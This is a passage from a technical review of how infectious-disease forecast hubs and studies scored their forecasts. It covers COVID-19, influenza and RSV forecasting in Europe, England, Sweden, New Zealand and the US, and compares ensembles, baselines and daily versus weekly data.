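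The results for both periods together support this decision. The ensemble predicted cases three and four weeks ahead no better than the baseline did. Its 95% intervals for cases four weeks ahead contained 13 of 19 outcomes in Germany and 10 of 19 in Poland. For deaths, the intervals contained close to 95% of outcomes even at four weeks.

### Checking the scores against other data

The hub let teams forecast counts from either the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) or Johns Hopkins University. Bracher and colleagues scored every forecast against both sets of counts, and the overall results barely differed. ECDC stopped publishing daily counts on 14 December 2020, just before the study ended, so the last week's outcome came from national sources. In the follow-up study, the main data came from the Robert Koch Institute and the Polish health ministry. Scores against the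 Johns Hopkins data were slightly worse, but the comparison between models was much the same.

Two datasets can agree and still both measure the epidemic poorly, because both depend on what national authorities report. On 24 November 2020, Poland added 22,000 cases from previous weeks to its record, more than the ensemble's average one-week-ahead error of about 14,200 for Polish cases. Two Polish teams allowed for the late cases in their forecasts, and the others did not.

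Poland also changed who could get a test. From early September a patient needed four symptoms at once, and from late October only one. Weekly case counts from before and after the change therefore measured different things.

The hub counted cases by the date national authorities received the report. Health authorities therefore rarely revised the figures afterwards, but teams had to predict the reporting delay as well as the epidemic. Counting by the start of symptoms would have followed the course of infection more closely, but that date was available for only 50 to 70% of German cases, and Poland did not publish it.

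### Changes of trend in early 2021

Restrictions were more stable in early 2021, and cases and deaths followed long upward or downward trends, which made the original baseline easy to beat. The organisers had added another baseline that continues the latest growth rate if the last three counts rise or fall steadily. For German cases one week ahead, the ensemble's relative WIS was 0.59 against the original baseline but 0.82 against the extrapolating one, so much of the ensemble's apparent skill in forecasting cases came from continuing a trend. For German deaths, the ensemble's WIS was 44% lower than the extrapolating baseline's, so it had predicted some of the changes in trend.

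The main surprise was the Alpha variant. In late February, German cases began to rise again after a long decline, and most models predicted the rise only after it had begun. Total cases give little warning of such a change because the decline of an old variant can hide the growth of a new one. Suppose an old variant causes 8,000 cases a week and declines by 20% every week, while a new one causes 1,000 and grows by 40%. The total falls from 9,000 to 6,840 over three weeks and then starts to rise, although neither variant's growth rate has changed. Teams that knew the new variant's share could have predicted the rise, but few had usable sequencing data.

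When the team behind Karlen-pypm added the variant to its model on 1 March, its German case forecast went from the most optimistic to the most pessimistic. One other model, ITWW-county_repro, had predicted an upturn as early as 15 February. It extrapolates growth county by county, so it may have detected the first local increases. But earlier in the decline, it had also predicted upturns that did not happen.

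Two Polish agent-based models, MOCOS-agent1 and ICM-agentModel, predicted the peak of Poland's spring wave, while most other models predicted that cases would keep rising. The two Polish teams had anticipated the tighter restrictions of 27 March and thought seasonal effects might also reduce cases. Two weeks ahead, MOCOS-agent1 had an average WIS of 11,380 for Polish cases over the whole period, against 16,241 for the ensemble. Bracher and colleagues regard this as a rare exception, but it suggests that local knowledge can extend the useful horizon of a case forecast.

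### The European COVID-19 Forecast Hub

In April 2021, the German and Polish project largely merged into the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which ECDC funded. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, 2023) evaluates the hub's forecasts from 8 March 2021 to 7 March 2022. The hub asked for forecasts of weekly cases and deaths in 32 countries, one to four weeks ahead, and collected them from 48 models. The evaluation compares 29 of these models with the hub's ensemble.

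Twenty-nine models forecast German cases one week ahead at some point, but only 12 ever made a four-week forecast for Liechtenstein. Because participation was so uneven, Sherratt and colleagues used the pairwise method to calculate each model's relative WIS, separately for each country, target and horizon. The ensemble's scores were better than 83% of the models' scores for cases and 91% for deaths. Its median relative WIS was 0.71. The contributed models had a median of 1.04, slightly worse than the baseline, so picking one of them at random would probably have been no better than carrying the last count forward.

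The ensemble's performance by horizon again depended on the target. The table gives its median relative WIS across countries.

| Target | 1 week ahead | 4 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Deaths | 0.69 | 0.76 |

At a one-week horizon, the ensemble had a slightly larger advantage for cases than for deaths. By four weeks, it had lost most of its advantage for cases, and its case intervals had become increasingly overconfident. Its 95% intervals for deaths were well calibrated at every horizon.

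Sherratt and colleagues give several reasons for the difference, besides the early warning that cases provide. The serial interval of COVID-19, the time between symptoms starting in one person and in the person they infect, is typically less than a week, so errors in a case forecast compound quickly. If the interval is five days and each infected person infects 10% more people than a team assumed, actual cases are about 14% above the team's forecast after one week and 70% above it after four.

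Deaths also follow infection after widely varying delays, so the deaths from a sharp spike in infections are spread over several weeks. Countries reported deaths more consistently than cases and corrected them less often. Finally, rising vaccination rates made trends in deaths change more slowly during that year, which helped models that extrapolate. This last advantage might not recur in another epidemic.

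### Mean and median ensembles

The European hub first built its ensemble by averaging the submitted quantiles. It switched to the median on 26 July 2021 because a few highly anomalous forecasts had made the ensemble's intervals extremely wide. Sherratt and colleagues later recalculated the mean and median ensembles for the whole year. The table gives both ensembles' scores relative to the baseline.

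| Weeks ahead | Cases, mean | Cases, median | Deaths, mean | Deaths, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 1.81 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.29 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 1.17 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 1.12 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.62 |

For deaths, the mean was worse than the baseline at three of the four horizons. Giving more weight to models with a good record reduced the mean's one-week score from 1.81 to 0.65 but left the median's at 0.61. Weighting thus seems to have helped mainly by reducing the influence of the models that had submitted the extreme values, which the median already does.

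The German and Polish hub found little difference between the mean and median ensembles. For German deaths two weeks ahead in autumn 2020, the mean had the better weighted interval score (WIS), 174 against 216. The hub's staff excluded forecasts that looked implausible before combining the rest, whereas the European hub checked the format automatically and used every valid file. This difference in screening probably explains much of the contrast between the two hubs' results. Sherratt and colleagues also suspect that the median's advantage depends on the quality of the submissions.

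A median ensemble can produce an unrealistic distribution when it combines few models and they disagree. On 2 November 2020, the German and Polish hub's median ensemble for Polish cases one week ahead had almost the same value for its 25% and 50% quantiles. Taken literally, this put a quarter of the probability in a tiny range. The mean ensemble produced a smoother and more realistic distribution.

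### One week for 32 countries

The European hub could use the US week for every country because Johns Hopkins published daily counts. A country's own bulletin may use the ISO week, which ends a day later. If cases are doubling every week, the ISO total is about 10% higher than the US one, so a forecast for one kind of week would look biased when scored against totals for the other.

The countries' data all came from Johns Hopkins, so they shared a format but varied in quality. Johns Hopkins took some figures from national authorities and added up others from regional ones, and Sherratt and colleagues found it hard to trace the source of delays and inconsistencies. They excluded forecasts for any week whose count later changed by more than 5%, and for the week after it. The US evaluation of death forecasts had instead used a later version of the data. Excluding revised weeks is fairer to the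 forecasting teams, who could not have known the corrected figures, but the scores then reflect better reporting than officials actually had.

### RespiCast

In 2023, ECDC launched RespiCast, a forecast hub for respiratory diseases. According to ECDC, its forecasts run one to four weeks ahead and cover COVID-19, influenza-like illness (ILI) and acute respiratory infection (ARI), a broader category that does not require a fever. Countries report doctors' diagnoses of ILI and ARI as weekly rates. With no daily counts to add up into weeks of its own, the hub has to use the countries' reporting weeks.

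*Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2025) covers the ILI and ARI forecasts for 26 countries in the winters of 2023/24 and 2024/25. In both winters, the ensemble had a lower WIS and absolute error than the baseline in most countries and forecasting rounds. It also beat the individual models in most countries and rounds. Its intervals were generally reliable but somewhat too narrow, especially in certain countries. Some countries had consistently larger relative errors than others.

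The ensemble's advantage shrank in some weeks. The evaluation suggests likely causes, including late reports, noisier data, changes in the epidemic and fewer participating teams. An ECDC modeller told Vaccines Today, in *Disease forecasting*, that participation grew from seven teams with 15 models in one season to ten teams with 25 models in the next.

RespiCast's ensemble could probably improve at longer horizons. *Chronos-2* (2026) tests a general-purpose forecasting model that had no special training for the task and used only past ILI and ARI rates. The model was competitive with the ensemble at short horizons and better at longer ones, especially for ARI.

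Reporting delays take up part of the forecast period. According to the *European Syndromic Indicators Forecasting Hub* (European Modelling Hubs), new data usually arrive on a Friday and run only to the end of the previous week. The first week without data is therefore almost over by the time teams can start submitting.

### Influcast

Italy started an ILI hub, Influcast, in the 2023/24 season. *Collaborative forecasting of influenza-like illness in Italy* (Fiandrino, Bizzotto and colleagues, 2025) covers its first 20 rounds, from mid-November to late March, with eight models from five teams. The models forecast ILI cases per 1,000 patients of the doctors who take part in surveillance, for Italy and its regions. Influcast's weeks run from Monday to Sunday. Its ensemble is the mean of the submitted quantiles.

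Nationally, the ensemble had a relative WIS of 0.57, and one transmission model did slightly better at 0.54. Four of the eight models had a higher WIS than the baseline, but only two had a larger error in their median forecasts. The other two had a smaller median error than the baseline but scored worse because their intervals were too narrow. Their 90% intervals contained 30% and 43% of outcomes. The ensemble's contained 80%, which Fiandrino and colleagues call slightly underconfident, although coverage below the stated level indicates overconfidence.

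The ensemble's median WIS rose from 0.33 cases per 1,000 patients at one week to 1.18 at four weeks. The baseline's median rose at a similar rate, so the ensemble's median stayed between 0.3 and 0.5 times the baseline's at every horizon. These ratios are lower than the overall 0.57, probably because medians are less affected by the worst rounds. The ensemble did worst in early and mid-December, just before the peak.

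This stability across horizons resembles the results for COVID-19 deaths more than those for COVID-19 cases, even though ILI, like cases, is an early indicator of infection. Seasonal influenza usually rises and falls once each winter without lockdowns, and the baseline misses both the rise and the fall. A single season is weak evidence. The ensemble beat the baseline in all 19 regions with data, but 17 of them peaked within the same three weeks, so they were far from 19 independent tests. Two other regions had no outcomes to score because they did not run ILI surveillance that winter.

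The reporting delay also changes what Influcast's horizons mean. Italy publishes each week's ILI rate on the Friday of the following week, and Influcast publishes its forecasts on the Wednesday after that. By then, the target week of a one-week-ahead forecast has already ended. The table compares the end of each target week with the day of the forecast.

| Label | COVID-19 hubs, Monday | Influcast, Wednesday |
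|---|---|---|
| 1 week ahead | 5 days later | 3 days earlier |
| 2 weeks ahead | 12 days later | 4 days later |
| 3 weeks ahead | 19 days later | 11 days later |
| 4 weeks ahead | 26 days later | 18 days later |

An Italian health official who received a four-week forecast thus had about two and a half weeks to act on it, eight days less than with a four-week forecast from the European COVID-19 hub. The models still had to predict four full weeks beyond their last official figure, which could itself change because some doctors reported late.

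## Daily hospital forecasts in England and Sweden

The original US hub collected daily admission forecasts because of an early formatting decision. English forecasters also predicted hospital numbers by day, but only two weeks ahead. Some worked directly with the people who run hospitals. The National Health Service (NHS) already collected COVID-19 admissions daily, so forecasters had an outcome for every day they predicted.

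### Hospital trusts in 2020/21

Meakin, Abbott and colleagues (2022), in *Comparative assessment of methods for short-term forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions*, forecast daily admissions for up to 129 NHS trusts, which typically run one to three hospitals each. They made forecasts on 30 Sundays from 4 October 2020 to 25 April 2021, a period that included two national lockdowns and the spread of the Alpha variant. Each forecast covered the next 14 days, but they scored only the predictions for days 7 and 14.

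They compared three models, each fitted to a trust's previous six weeks of data:

- a time-series model, which averages three methods that use only past admissions
- a regression model, which also uses local cases from seven days earlier
- a convolution model, which converts local cases into later admissions.

The convolution model calculates the expected admissions on day *t* as

admissions(*t*) = *a* × Σ *w*(*d*) × cases(*t* − *d*)

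where the sum runs over possible delays *d*, *a* is the share of cases that hospitals admit, and *w*(*d*) is the proportion of those admissions that follow *d* days after the case report. An ensemble took the mean of the three models' values at each quantile.

The baseline carried the latest day's count forward, with a normal distribution around it. Its standard deviation *h* days ahead was

σ(*h*) = σ₁ × √*h*

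where σ₁ is the standard deviation of past day-to-day changes. The square root comes from treating each day's change as independent, so that the variances add up. If a trust has just admitted 30 patients and σ₁ is 4, the 90% interval is 13 to 47 at 7 days and 5 to 55 at 14.

This rule suits a count that drifts, but it exaggerates the uncertainty of one that only fluctuates around a stable average. If a trust expects 16 admissions every day with Poisson noise, the difference between any two days has a standard deviation of about 5.7, however far apart they are, but the baseline would use a standard deviation of 15 at 7 days and 21 at 14 days. In the actual forecasts, the baseline's intervals at 14 days were almost twice as wide as the ensemble's. Noise in the daily counts may therefore have made the baseline easier to beat.

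A weekly reporting cycle probably affected these scores less than the US hub's. The forecasts were exactly a week apart, so every outcome at day 7 or 14 fell on the same weekday. Meakin and colleagues also judged that the trusts' data had no consistent weekly cycle and left weekday effects out of their admission models.

### The best model at 7 days and at 14

At 7 days, the convolution model was the best single model, with a WIS 21% below the baseline's. The other two models scored 16% and 17% below the baseline. At 14 days, the convolution model was 9% worse than the baseline. The model beat the baseline in 118 of the 129 trusts at 7 days but in only 81 at 14 days. The ensemble's advantage over the baseline shrank much less, from 29% to 24%.

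Patients usually enter hospital within about a week of becoming a reported case, so a 14-day admission forecast depends largely on cases that nobody has reported yet. For those cases, the convolution model had to rely on forecasts that assumed no change in transmission. Two of its worst 7-day forecasts were those of 3 and 10 January 2021, just before and after England's third lockdown began.

Meakin and colleagues reran the models with the case numbers that actually followed instead of case forecasts. The convolution model's WIS at 14 days fell from 9% above the baseline's to 33% below it. Poor case forecasts therefore caused much of the model's failure, but not all of it, because it still scored worse than the baseline on some dates. The ensemble's WIS improved by only about 15%, so Meakin and colleagues recommend looking for better predictors or additional models instead of concentrating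 on case forecasts.

The ensemble ranked first for only 12% of the individual targets, compared with 43% for the convolution model, but the ensemble ranked first or second for 57% and rarely did very badly. Its consistency at the level of single hospital groups matches what ensembles showed for US deaths.

### Simulated outbreaks and a check on Swedish data

Béchade, Lundh and Gerlee (2025), in *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data*, compared the same two horizons over a much wider range of epidemics. They used an agent-based model to simulate outbreaks among a million people with Sweden's population structure. They halved, kept or doubled each of four disease parameters and ran the resulting 81 combinations with each of four mobility patterns, which produced 324 outbreaks of 300 days each.

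Every 20 days, 14 models forecast the number of patients in hospital 7 and 14 days later. This is a daily count of occupied beds, not new admissions. The table gives the average rank of selected models by WIS, scaled so that 0 is the best possible rank and 1 the worst.

| Model | Type | 7 days | 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAR | Autoregressive | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| ARIMA | Autoregressive | 0.31 | 0.36 |
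| Linear regression | Autoregressive | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| SIRH3 | Transmission | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| SEIR-Mob | Transmission | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| SIRH4 | Transmission | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Moving average | Baseline | 0.62 | 0.56 |

Autoregressive models predict from previous days' values. They all ranked worse at 14 days than at 7, while the transmission models, which Béchade and colleagues call mechanistic, all ranked better. VAR, which uses cases and mobility as well as past hospital numbers, remained first, but SIRH3 replaced ARIMA in second place.

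The gain was relative, because when some models fall in a ranking, others have to rise, and even the baseline rose. The ranks do not show whether the transmission models' own errors grew. These models also had an advantage they might not have in a real epidemic, because the data came from a simulation of transmission.

The choice of score could affect a model's ranking more than the horizon did. Exponential regression was among the best models by the root mean squared error of its central forecasts, with an average rank of 0.34 at 7 days and 0.33 at 14. Its average rank by WIS was worse, at 0.55 and 0.54, because its intervals were sometimes far too wide.

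Béchade and colleagues also tested how much VAR and SEIR-Mob depended on daily case or mobility data, keeping the hospital data daily. VAR got steadily worse as the interval between data points grew from one day to about 20. SEIR-Mob, which uses mobility but not case data, did slightly better with a point every ten days, possibly because filling the gaps with straight lines happened to suit one of the mobility patterns. They recommend SEIR-Mob over VAR if the extra data arrive only weekly.

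An adaptive ensemble that chose five models according to the current reproduction number had the best WIS of the six ensembles, and a plain median scored nearly as well. The median ensemble's percentage error tended to be larger when the models' 7-day forecasts differed more, with a correlation of 0.51. A hospital could see that disagreement on the day it received the forecast, but Béchade and colleagues want more validation before anyone relies on it.

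They then forecast the number of COVID-19 patients in Swedish hospitals during 2020. The adaptive ensemble had an average WIS of 73.8 and the median ensemble 77.4, and both beat VAR and ARIMA. This test covered only 7-day forecasts and included no individual transmission model. It supports the results for ensembles, but the transmission models' gain at 14 days remains untested on real data.

### England's winter forecasts

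The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), which handles infectious disease threats in England, routinely makes daily forecasts. *Forecasting COVID-19, Influenza and RSV hospitalisations over winter 2023/24 in England*, by Mellor, Tang and colleagues, describes one season of these forecasts. It appeared as a preprint in 2024 and in the International Journal of Epidemiology in 2025.

Each week, the team forecast daily admissions for the next 14 days, by trust for COVID-19 and for larger areas for influenza and RSV. It also forecast the number of beds occupied by COVID-19 and influenza patients. The team agreed on the 14-day horizon with users as a compromise, because a longer forecast would have been too uncertain and a shorter one would have left less time to act. Mellor and colleagues do not give a similar reason for the daily resolution.

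Users received the median, a 90% interval, and the probabilities that numbers would rise by more than 20% over two weeks, fall by more than 20%, or stay between those limits. The published charts show seven-day averages of the forecasts and outcomes for clarity. The team made and scored forecasts for each day, but the evaluation combines all 14 horizons in one average.

| Target | National error | National 90% coverage | Regional error | Regional 90% coverage |
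|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 admissions | 27.3% | 43.9% | 34.0% | 83.5% |
| Influenza admissions | 30.9% | 80.7% | 48.4% | 87.5% |
| RSV admissions | 15.7% | 77.9% | 37.7% | 85.9% |
| COVID-19 beds | 10.7% | 52.6% | 14.9% | 81.0% |
| Influenza beds | 10.0% | 88.9% | 18.9% | 86.1% |

National forecasts of admissions had smaller percentage errors than regional ones but worse coverage. As with daily counts in small US states, noise probably widened the regional intervals enough to cover much of the error in the growth rate that all regions share. Bed numbers were easier to forecast than admissions because they change more slowly and depend partly on patients already admitted.

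The single average over 14 days has a drawback, since it cannot show a reversal like the convolution model's in the trust forecasts.

Kennedy, Ferguson and colleagues (2026) used two scores for the next season in *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*. They averaged a population-adjusted WIS over all 14 days because users saw the forecasts for every day. They scored the predicted direction only on day 14, the only day for which users saw a direction. The direction was based on a comparison of seven-day averages, and its 20% threshold is roughly equal to two successive weekly rises of 10% (1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21).

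For influenza, the national ensemble was 47% better on daily counts than the average three-model ensemble that the team built afterwards, but 22% worse on direction. The later ensembles benefited from revised data and end-of-season settings, so the result on counts is the more impressive of the two. The most likely direction was correct in 63% of national influenza forecasts and 56% of national COVID-19 forecasts. For local NHS areas, the figures were 51% and 35%, with 33% expected by chance.

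### Beds and staff

A daily forecast can show a bed shortage that a weekly total does not. Suppose a hospital admits 70 patients a week and each needs a bed for three days. If 10 arrive every day, it needs 30 beds. If 16 arrive on each of Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday and the other 22 come later in the week, it needs 48 beds on Wednesday.

UKHSA's bed forecasts use a similar calculation, combining forecast admissions with an estimate of how long patients stay. However, daily forecasts help with a roster only if the model can predict which days will be busy. A model can learn a regular weekly pattern, and most of UKHSA's models for 2024/25 included one, but it cannot predict a random cluster of patients.

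There is good evidence that managers used these forecasts. NHS and UKHSA planners had an influenza model in winter 2022/23, according to *Forecasting influenza hospital admissions within English sub-regions* (2023). Mellor and colleagues report that a year later NHS England shared UKHSA's forecasts at weekly regional meetings, where managers discussed hospital capacity and how hospitals could help one another. Kennedy and colleagues listed managers of beds and staff among the users, but found no consensus on which geographic level mattered most or whether counts were more useful than the direction of change.

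The service also stopped when hospitals were busiest, because the 2024/25 influenza wave peaked during a two-week Christmas pause that UKHSA and its users had agreed. Each forecast covered two weeks, so the last one issued before the pause had almost run out by the end of it.

*Evaluation of a pragmatic approach to predicting COVID-19-positive hospital bed occupancy* (Lovett, Woodcock and colleagues, 2025) gives the most concrete account of how forecasts were used in a decision. In 2021 and early 2022, analysts in North West London predicted the number of beds occupied by COVID-19 patients for each of the next 3 to 10 days. They updated the predictions twice a week, and health service leaders discussed them at weekly command meetings. Lovett and colleagues report that the predictions helped the leaders open and close COVID-19 areas safely.

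The better of the two models had an average error of 10.8% until mid-October 2021 and 20.0% over the next two months. When Omicron arrived, the error rose to 110.4%, and only 8% of outcomes fell inside the 95% intervals. On 21 July, during its most accurate period, the model predicted 162, 165 and 171 occupied beds for 26 to 28 July. The recorded numbers were 151, 192 and 161. The forecast followed the general rise but missed the jump on 27 July, which would have mattered most for that day's staffing if it was real and not a reporting error.

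These accounts all come from people who worked on the forecasts, and none compares hospitals that had the forecasts with hospitals that did not. They show that planners used day-by-day forecasts, but not that anyone acted on the number for a particular day. Decisions to open a ward or arrange help from another hospital may depend more on the level and direction of demand over a week or two than on a single day's number.

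Daily data may also be a useful input to weekly forecasts. Welsh Government's *Retrospective analysis of short-term projections* (2025) evaluates a UKHSA model adapted for Wales in 2023/24. Its charts show weekly admissions, and users particularly valued maps of the expected change over two weeks. The average national error was 17% for COVID-19, for which the team had daily data, and 42 to 43% for RSV and influenza, for which it had only weekly data.

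The Welsh Government suggests that the daily data may explain the difference. England's results are compatible with this, since UKHSA had daily data for all three viruses and forecast RSV best. But England is much larger, the two evaluations measure error differently, and influenza and RSV follow different courses from COVID-19. The Welsh COVID-19 forecasts also had the worst coverage of the three viruses, with 68% of observations falling within the 95% intervals, compared with 96% for influenza. Separating the effect of daily data from that of the virus would require daily and weekly versions of the same series.

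## Studies that compare daily and weekly data directly

Several studies compare daily and weekly resolution for the same disease and place, but they change different things. Resolution can refer to

- the input, meaning the data that a team gives its model
- the model's time step, meaning whether it works through the epidemic day by day or week by week
- the forecast that evaluators score.

The data, the model and the forecast don't have to use the same time step. A team can receive weekly totals, simulate every day in between and submit weekly totals again. A study that finds smaller errors for weekly forecasts therefore doesn't show whether a health agency can stop collecting daily data.

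### Averaging daily forecasts into weekly ones

Albrecht, Broderick and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting severe respiratory disease hospitalizations using machine learning algorithms*, changed only the forecast that was scored. They forecast admissions for severe acute respiratory infection, meaning a recent cough and fever that require a hospital stay, at two public hospitals in Auckland, New Zealand, that serve more than 900,000 people. Surveillance paused every summer, so each of the eight years from 2012 to 2019 provided only 152 days of data. For each day of the test, the models forecast the next 21 days.

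Albrecht and colleagues evaluated the same forecasts from two neural networks, the Temporal Fusion Transformer and DeepAR, at daily and weekly resolution. At daily resolution, they compared the prediction for the middle day of each week (days 4, 11 and 18) with the observed value for that day. At weekly resolution, they compared the average of the week's seven predictions with the average of the seven observed values. The weekly forecasts had a lower percentage error and more reliable prediction intervals.

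However, each value in the daily series was the average of that day's admissions and those of the six days before it. Albrecht and colleagues smoothed the counts this way because admissions fluctuated strongly from day to day and changed at weekends. The value for day 7 was therefore the average of the first seven days of the forecast, which is a weekly total divided by seven. Averaging seven such values draws on 13 days of admissions, so the study compares a weekly average with an even smoother one.

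The measured benefit is probably smaller than it would be for raw counts, because averaging raw counts over a week reduces independent daily noise by 62%, while the extra averaging in the second and third weeks of the Auckland forecasts reduces it by only about 18%.

The smoother weekly target was easier to predict, so the lower error doesn't mean that the models had become more skilful. Albrecht and colleagues compared the models' daily and weekly errors, but not their advantage over a baseline. In some years, the weekly forecasts for the second and third weeks had a negative R², which means that a flat line at the average of the observed values would have been closer. Even the first-week forecasts missed peaks in mid-August 2014 and 2018. Albrecht and colleagues consider only the first-week forecasts accurate enough to help with staffing and scheduling surgery, and they suggest that a weekly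 trend may be all a hospital needs for this.

### Rebuilding daily cases from weekly totals

Nash, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting COVID-19 cases in US states using reconstructed incidence data*, changed the input instead. They used a renewal model, which calculates today's expected cases from those of previous days:

expected cases(*t*) = *R* × Σ *g*(*s*) × cases(*t* − *s*)

Here *R* is the reproduction number and *g*(*s*) is the probability of a serial interval of *s* days. The serial interval in the study averaged 4.8 days. A weekly series is too coarse for this calculation because many people infect others who fall ill within the same week. Modellers sometimes express the serial interval in weeks, but this fails when the interval is shorter than a week.

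An earlier paper by several of the same researchers, *Estimating the epidemic reproduction number from temporally aggregated incidence data* (Nash, Bhatt and colleagues, 2023), solves this by reconstructing the daily counts with an expectation-maximisation algorithm. This standard method alternates between estimating unobserved values and estimating the parameters that produced them.

1. Divide each week's total evenly among its seven days.
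2. In the expectation step, use these daily counts to estimate one value of *R* for each week.
3. Convert each *R* into a daily growth rate *r*, using *R* = 1 / Σ exp(−*rs*) *g*(*s*).
4. In the maximisation step, redistribute each week's total along the curve *k* × exp(*rt*), where *t* runs from 1 to 7. The constant *k* makes the seven values add up to the reported total.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the daily counts stop changing.

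Suppose cases double from 700 one week to 1,400 the next. The algorithm first splits the second week's cases evenly, at 200 a day. If its final growth estimate is 10% a day, the reconstructed counts rise from 148 on the first day to 261 on the last and still add up to 1,400. In the 2023 simulations, the reconstructed counts hardly changed after five rounds.

Each week follows a smooth curve, so the reconstruction contains no weekend effect and cannot recover a real change within the week. If a lockdown on a Wednesday suddenly reduces transmission, the reconstructed series shows a more gradual change that appears to begin on the first day of that week, before the lockdown. The curves for neighbouring weeks may also not meet, which creates artificial jumps.

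Nash and colleagues (2023) summed three daily series by week, reconstructed daily counts from the weekly totals, and estimated the reproduction number from both the original and the reconstructed counts. The table shows how closely the two sets of estimates agreed, measured by R², where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Data | *R* estimated over seven days | *R* estimated for single days |
|---|---|---|
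| Respiratory illness in the US military, 5 weeks | 0.91 | 0.13 |
| UK COVID-19 cases, 97 weeks | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| UK COVID-19 deaths, 96 weeks | 0.98 | 0.80 |

The poor agreement for single days does not necessarily mean that the reconstruction lost useful information. In the military data, the estimates from reported counts jumped with the Monday peak in clinic visits. Agreement was best for UK deaths, which were recorded by date of death and had little weekly cycle. In simulations with an artificial weekend effect, the reconstructed counts gave more accurate estimates than the reported daily counts, although Nash and colleagues concede that the effect they added was extreme.

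### Forecasts for 13 US states

The 2026 study tests whether this also works for forecasting. Nash and colleagues chose 13 states, with about 45% of the US population, that reported COVID-19 cases on most days from March 2020 to February 2022. They added up the daily cases by week, reconstructed daily counts from the weekly totals, and ran the same model with a daily time step on both the reported and reconstructed series. Each forecast covered 28 days and assumed that *R* would stay at its average over the last ten days. For both series, they scored the forecasts as weekly totals on the log scale, using the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which the WIS approximates.

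The two versions performed almost equally well at each of the four weekly horizons when averaged over all the states. The weekday on which a forecast started also made little difference overall, though it mattered in some states. In North Dakota, for example, forecasts from reported data were consistently worse when the data ended on a Friday or Sunday.

The main exception was the first phase of the pandemic, from March to May 2020, when forecasts from the true daily data were slightly better for almost every starting day and horizon. Nash and colleagues conclude that health agencies should prioritise daily reporting early in an outbreak. This is plausible, because growth can change considerably within a week at that stage. But they also suggest that a single serial interval for the whole two years may have fitted the early months badly, which could also explain the difference.

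Three features of the design affect how far the result applies. First, the model estimated *R* over ten days, which smoothed away much of the detail in the daily series. Some of the reporting cycle remained, because a ten-day window contains three weekdays twice and the model had no separate factors for weekdays. Both problems made it harder for daily data to show an advantage, and a better daily model might have gained more from the same data.

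The study also gave both versions data up to the same day. In practice, a team with only weekly totals often has older information. On a Friday, a daily series might run to Thursday, while the last complete US week ended on the previous Saturday, five days earlier. The study therefore measures the effect of losing daily detail, but not the effect of waiting for the week to end.

The choice of states probably favoured the daily data. Nash and colleagues selected states with regular daily reporting and excluded forecasts that followed weeks with suspicious zeros. Many other states reported on only four or five days a week by 2021, so their daily data would have been harder to use.

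### Fitting a daily model to weekly totals

A team can also skip the reconstruction and fit a daily model directly to the weekly totals. The model calculates an expected count for each day, adds up seven of them and compares only the sum with the data:

expected weekly total = *μ*₁ + *μ*₂ + … + *μ*₇

Many daily patterns can produce the same total, so the model needs another assumption to choose between them, usually that transmission changes gradually.

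Steyn, Parag and colleagues (2025), in *A primer on inference and prediction with epidemic renewal models*, fitted three versions of a renewal model to national COVID-19 cases in New Zealand from 1 April to 9 July 2024. The first used daily cases and estimated a reporting factor for each weekday, the second used weekly totals, and the third used daily cases but ignored the weekly cycle. All three produced similar estimates of the reproduction number, though those from the model with weekday factors were slightly less uncertain in some periods.

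The three models differed more in their estimates of noise. Steyn and colleagues describe the variance of a count as μ + φμ², where μ is its expected value and φ measures the variation beyond Poisson noise. The estimate of φ was 0.011 for the model with weekday factors, 0.008 for the weekly model and 0.073 for the model that ignored the weekly cycle. Taking square roots gives extra random variation of about 10%, 9% and 27% of the expected count. The third model treated the regular drop at weekends as random noise, which made its forecasts less precise. Its CRPS was 2.6 times that of the model with weekday factors on the fitting data and 1.5 times on the next four weeks.

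Accounting for the weekly cycle clearly mattered for daily data. Steyn and colleagues did not compare the scores of the better daily model and the weekly model, so we can't tell from the study which performed better. They warn that such scores are less useful when models are fitted to different data. They could have compared the two models directly by adding up the daily model's simulated cases by week, but the test would have been small because the period contained only 14 complete weeks. In the four-week forecasts, the 95% intervals of all three models contained every outcome, so the intervals were probably too wide.

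Goldwasser and colleagues fitted their model of the reproduction number to weekly totals in the same way. On simulated influenza admissions, the estimates for past dates were nearly identical to those from daily data. They describe the results for the most recent week as encouraging but did not test this version comprehensively. The simulation was also a favourable test, because the model was given the correct delay between infection and admission. With real data, errors in the assumed delay could matter more for weekly totals, which provide less information than daily data to correct them.

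### Changing the model's time step

The *Temporal aggregation guide* in the documentation for Epinowcast, an open-source nowcasting package, compares four nowcasting models of COVID-19 hospitalisations in Germany. This comparison is the only one of these tests in which the time step also changes. Because these are nowcasts, the results concern late reports and not the future course of the epidemic.

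One model uses weekly totals and a weekly time step. The other three use a daily time step, but two of them receive new reports only on Wednesdays. These reports give a separate count for each day, so the data are as detailed as a daily feed but less up to date. One of these two models learns the reporting cycle from the data, while the other assumes that all reports arrive on Wednesday. The table gives the CRPS for each model, in hospitalisations.

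| Time step | Reports used | CRPS for weekly totals | CRPS for daily counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week | Weekly totals | 79 | Not available |
| Day | Wednesdays, cycle learned | 32 | 7.5 |
| Day | Wednesdays, cycle assumed | 21 | 6.0 |
| Day | Every day | 43 | 5.6 |

In Epinowcast's guide, all three daily models scored better on the weekly totals than the weekly model. The guide describes the difference as roughly an order of magnitude, but the scores in its table differ by a factor of 1.8 to 3.8. The series had turned at the end of the period, but the weekly model, which was fitted to only four observations, projected that the previous rise would continue. According to the guide, the gap should be smaller when an epidemic changes slowly.

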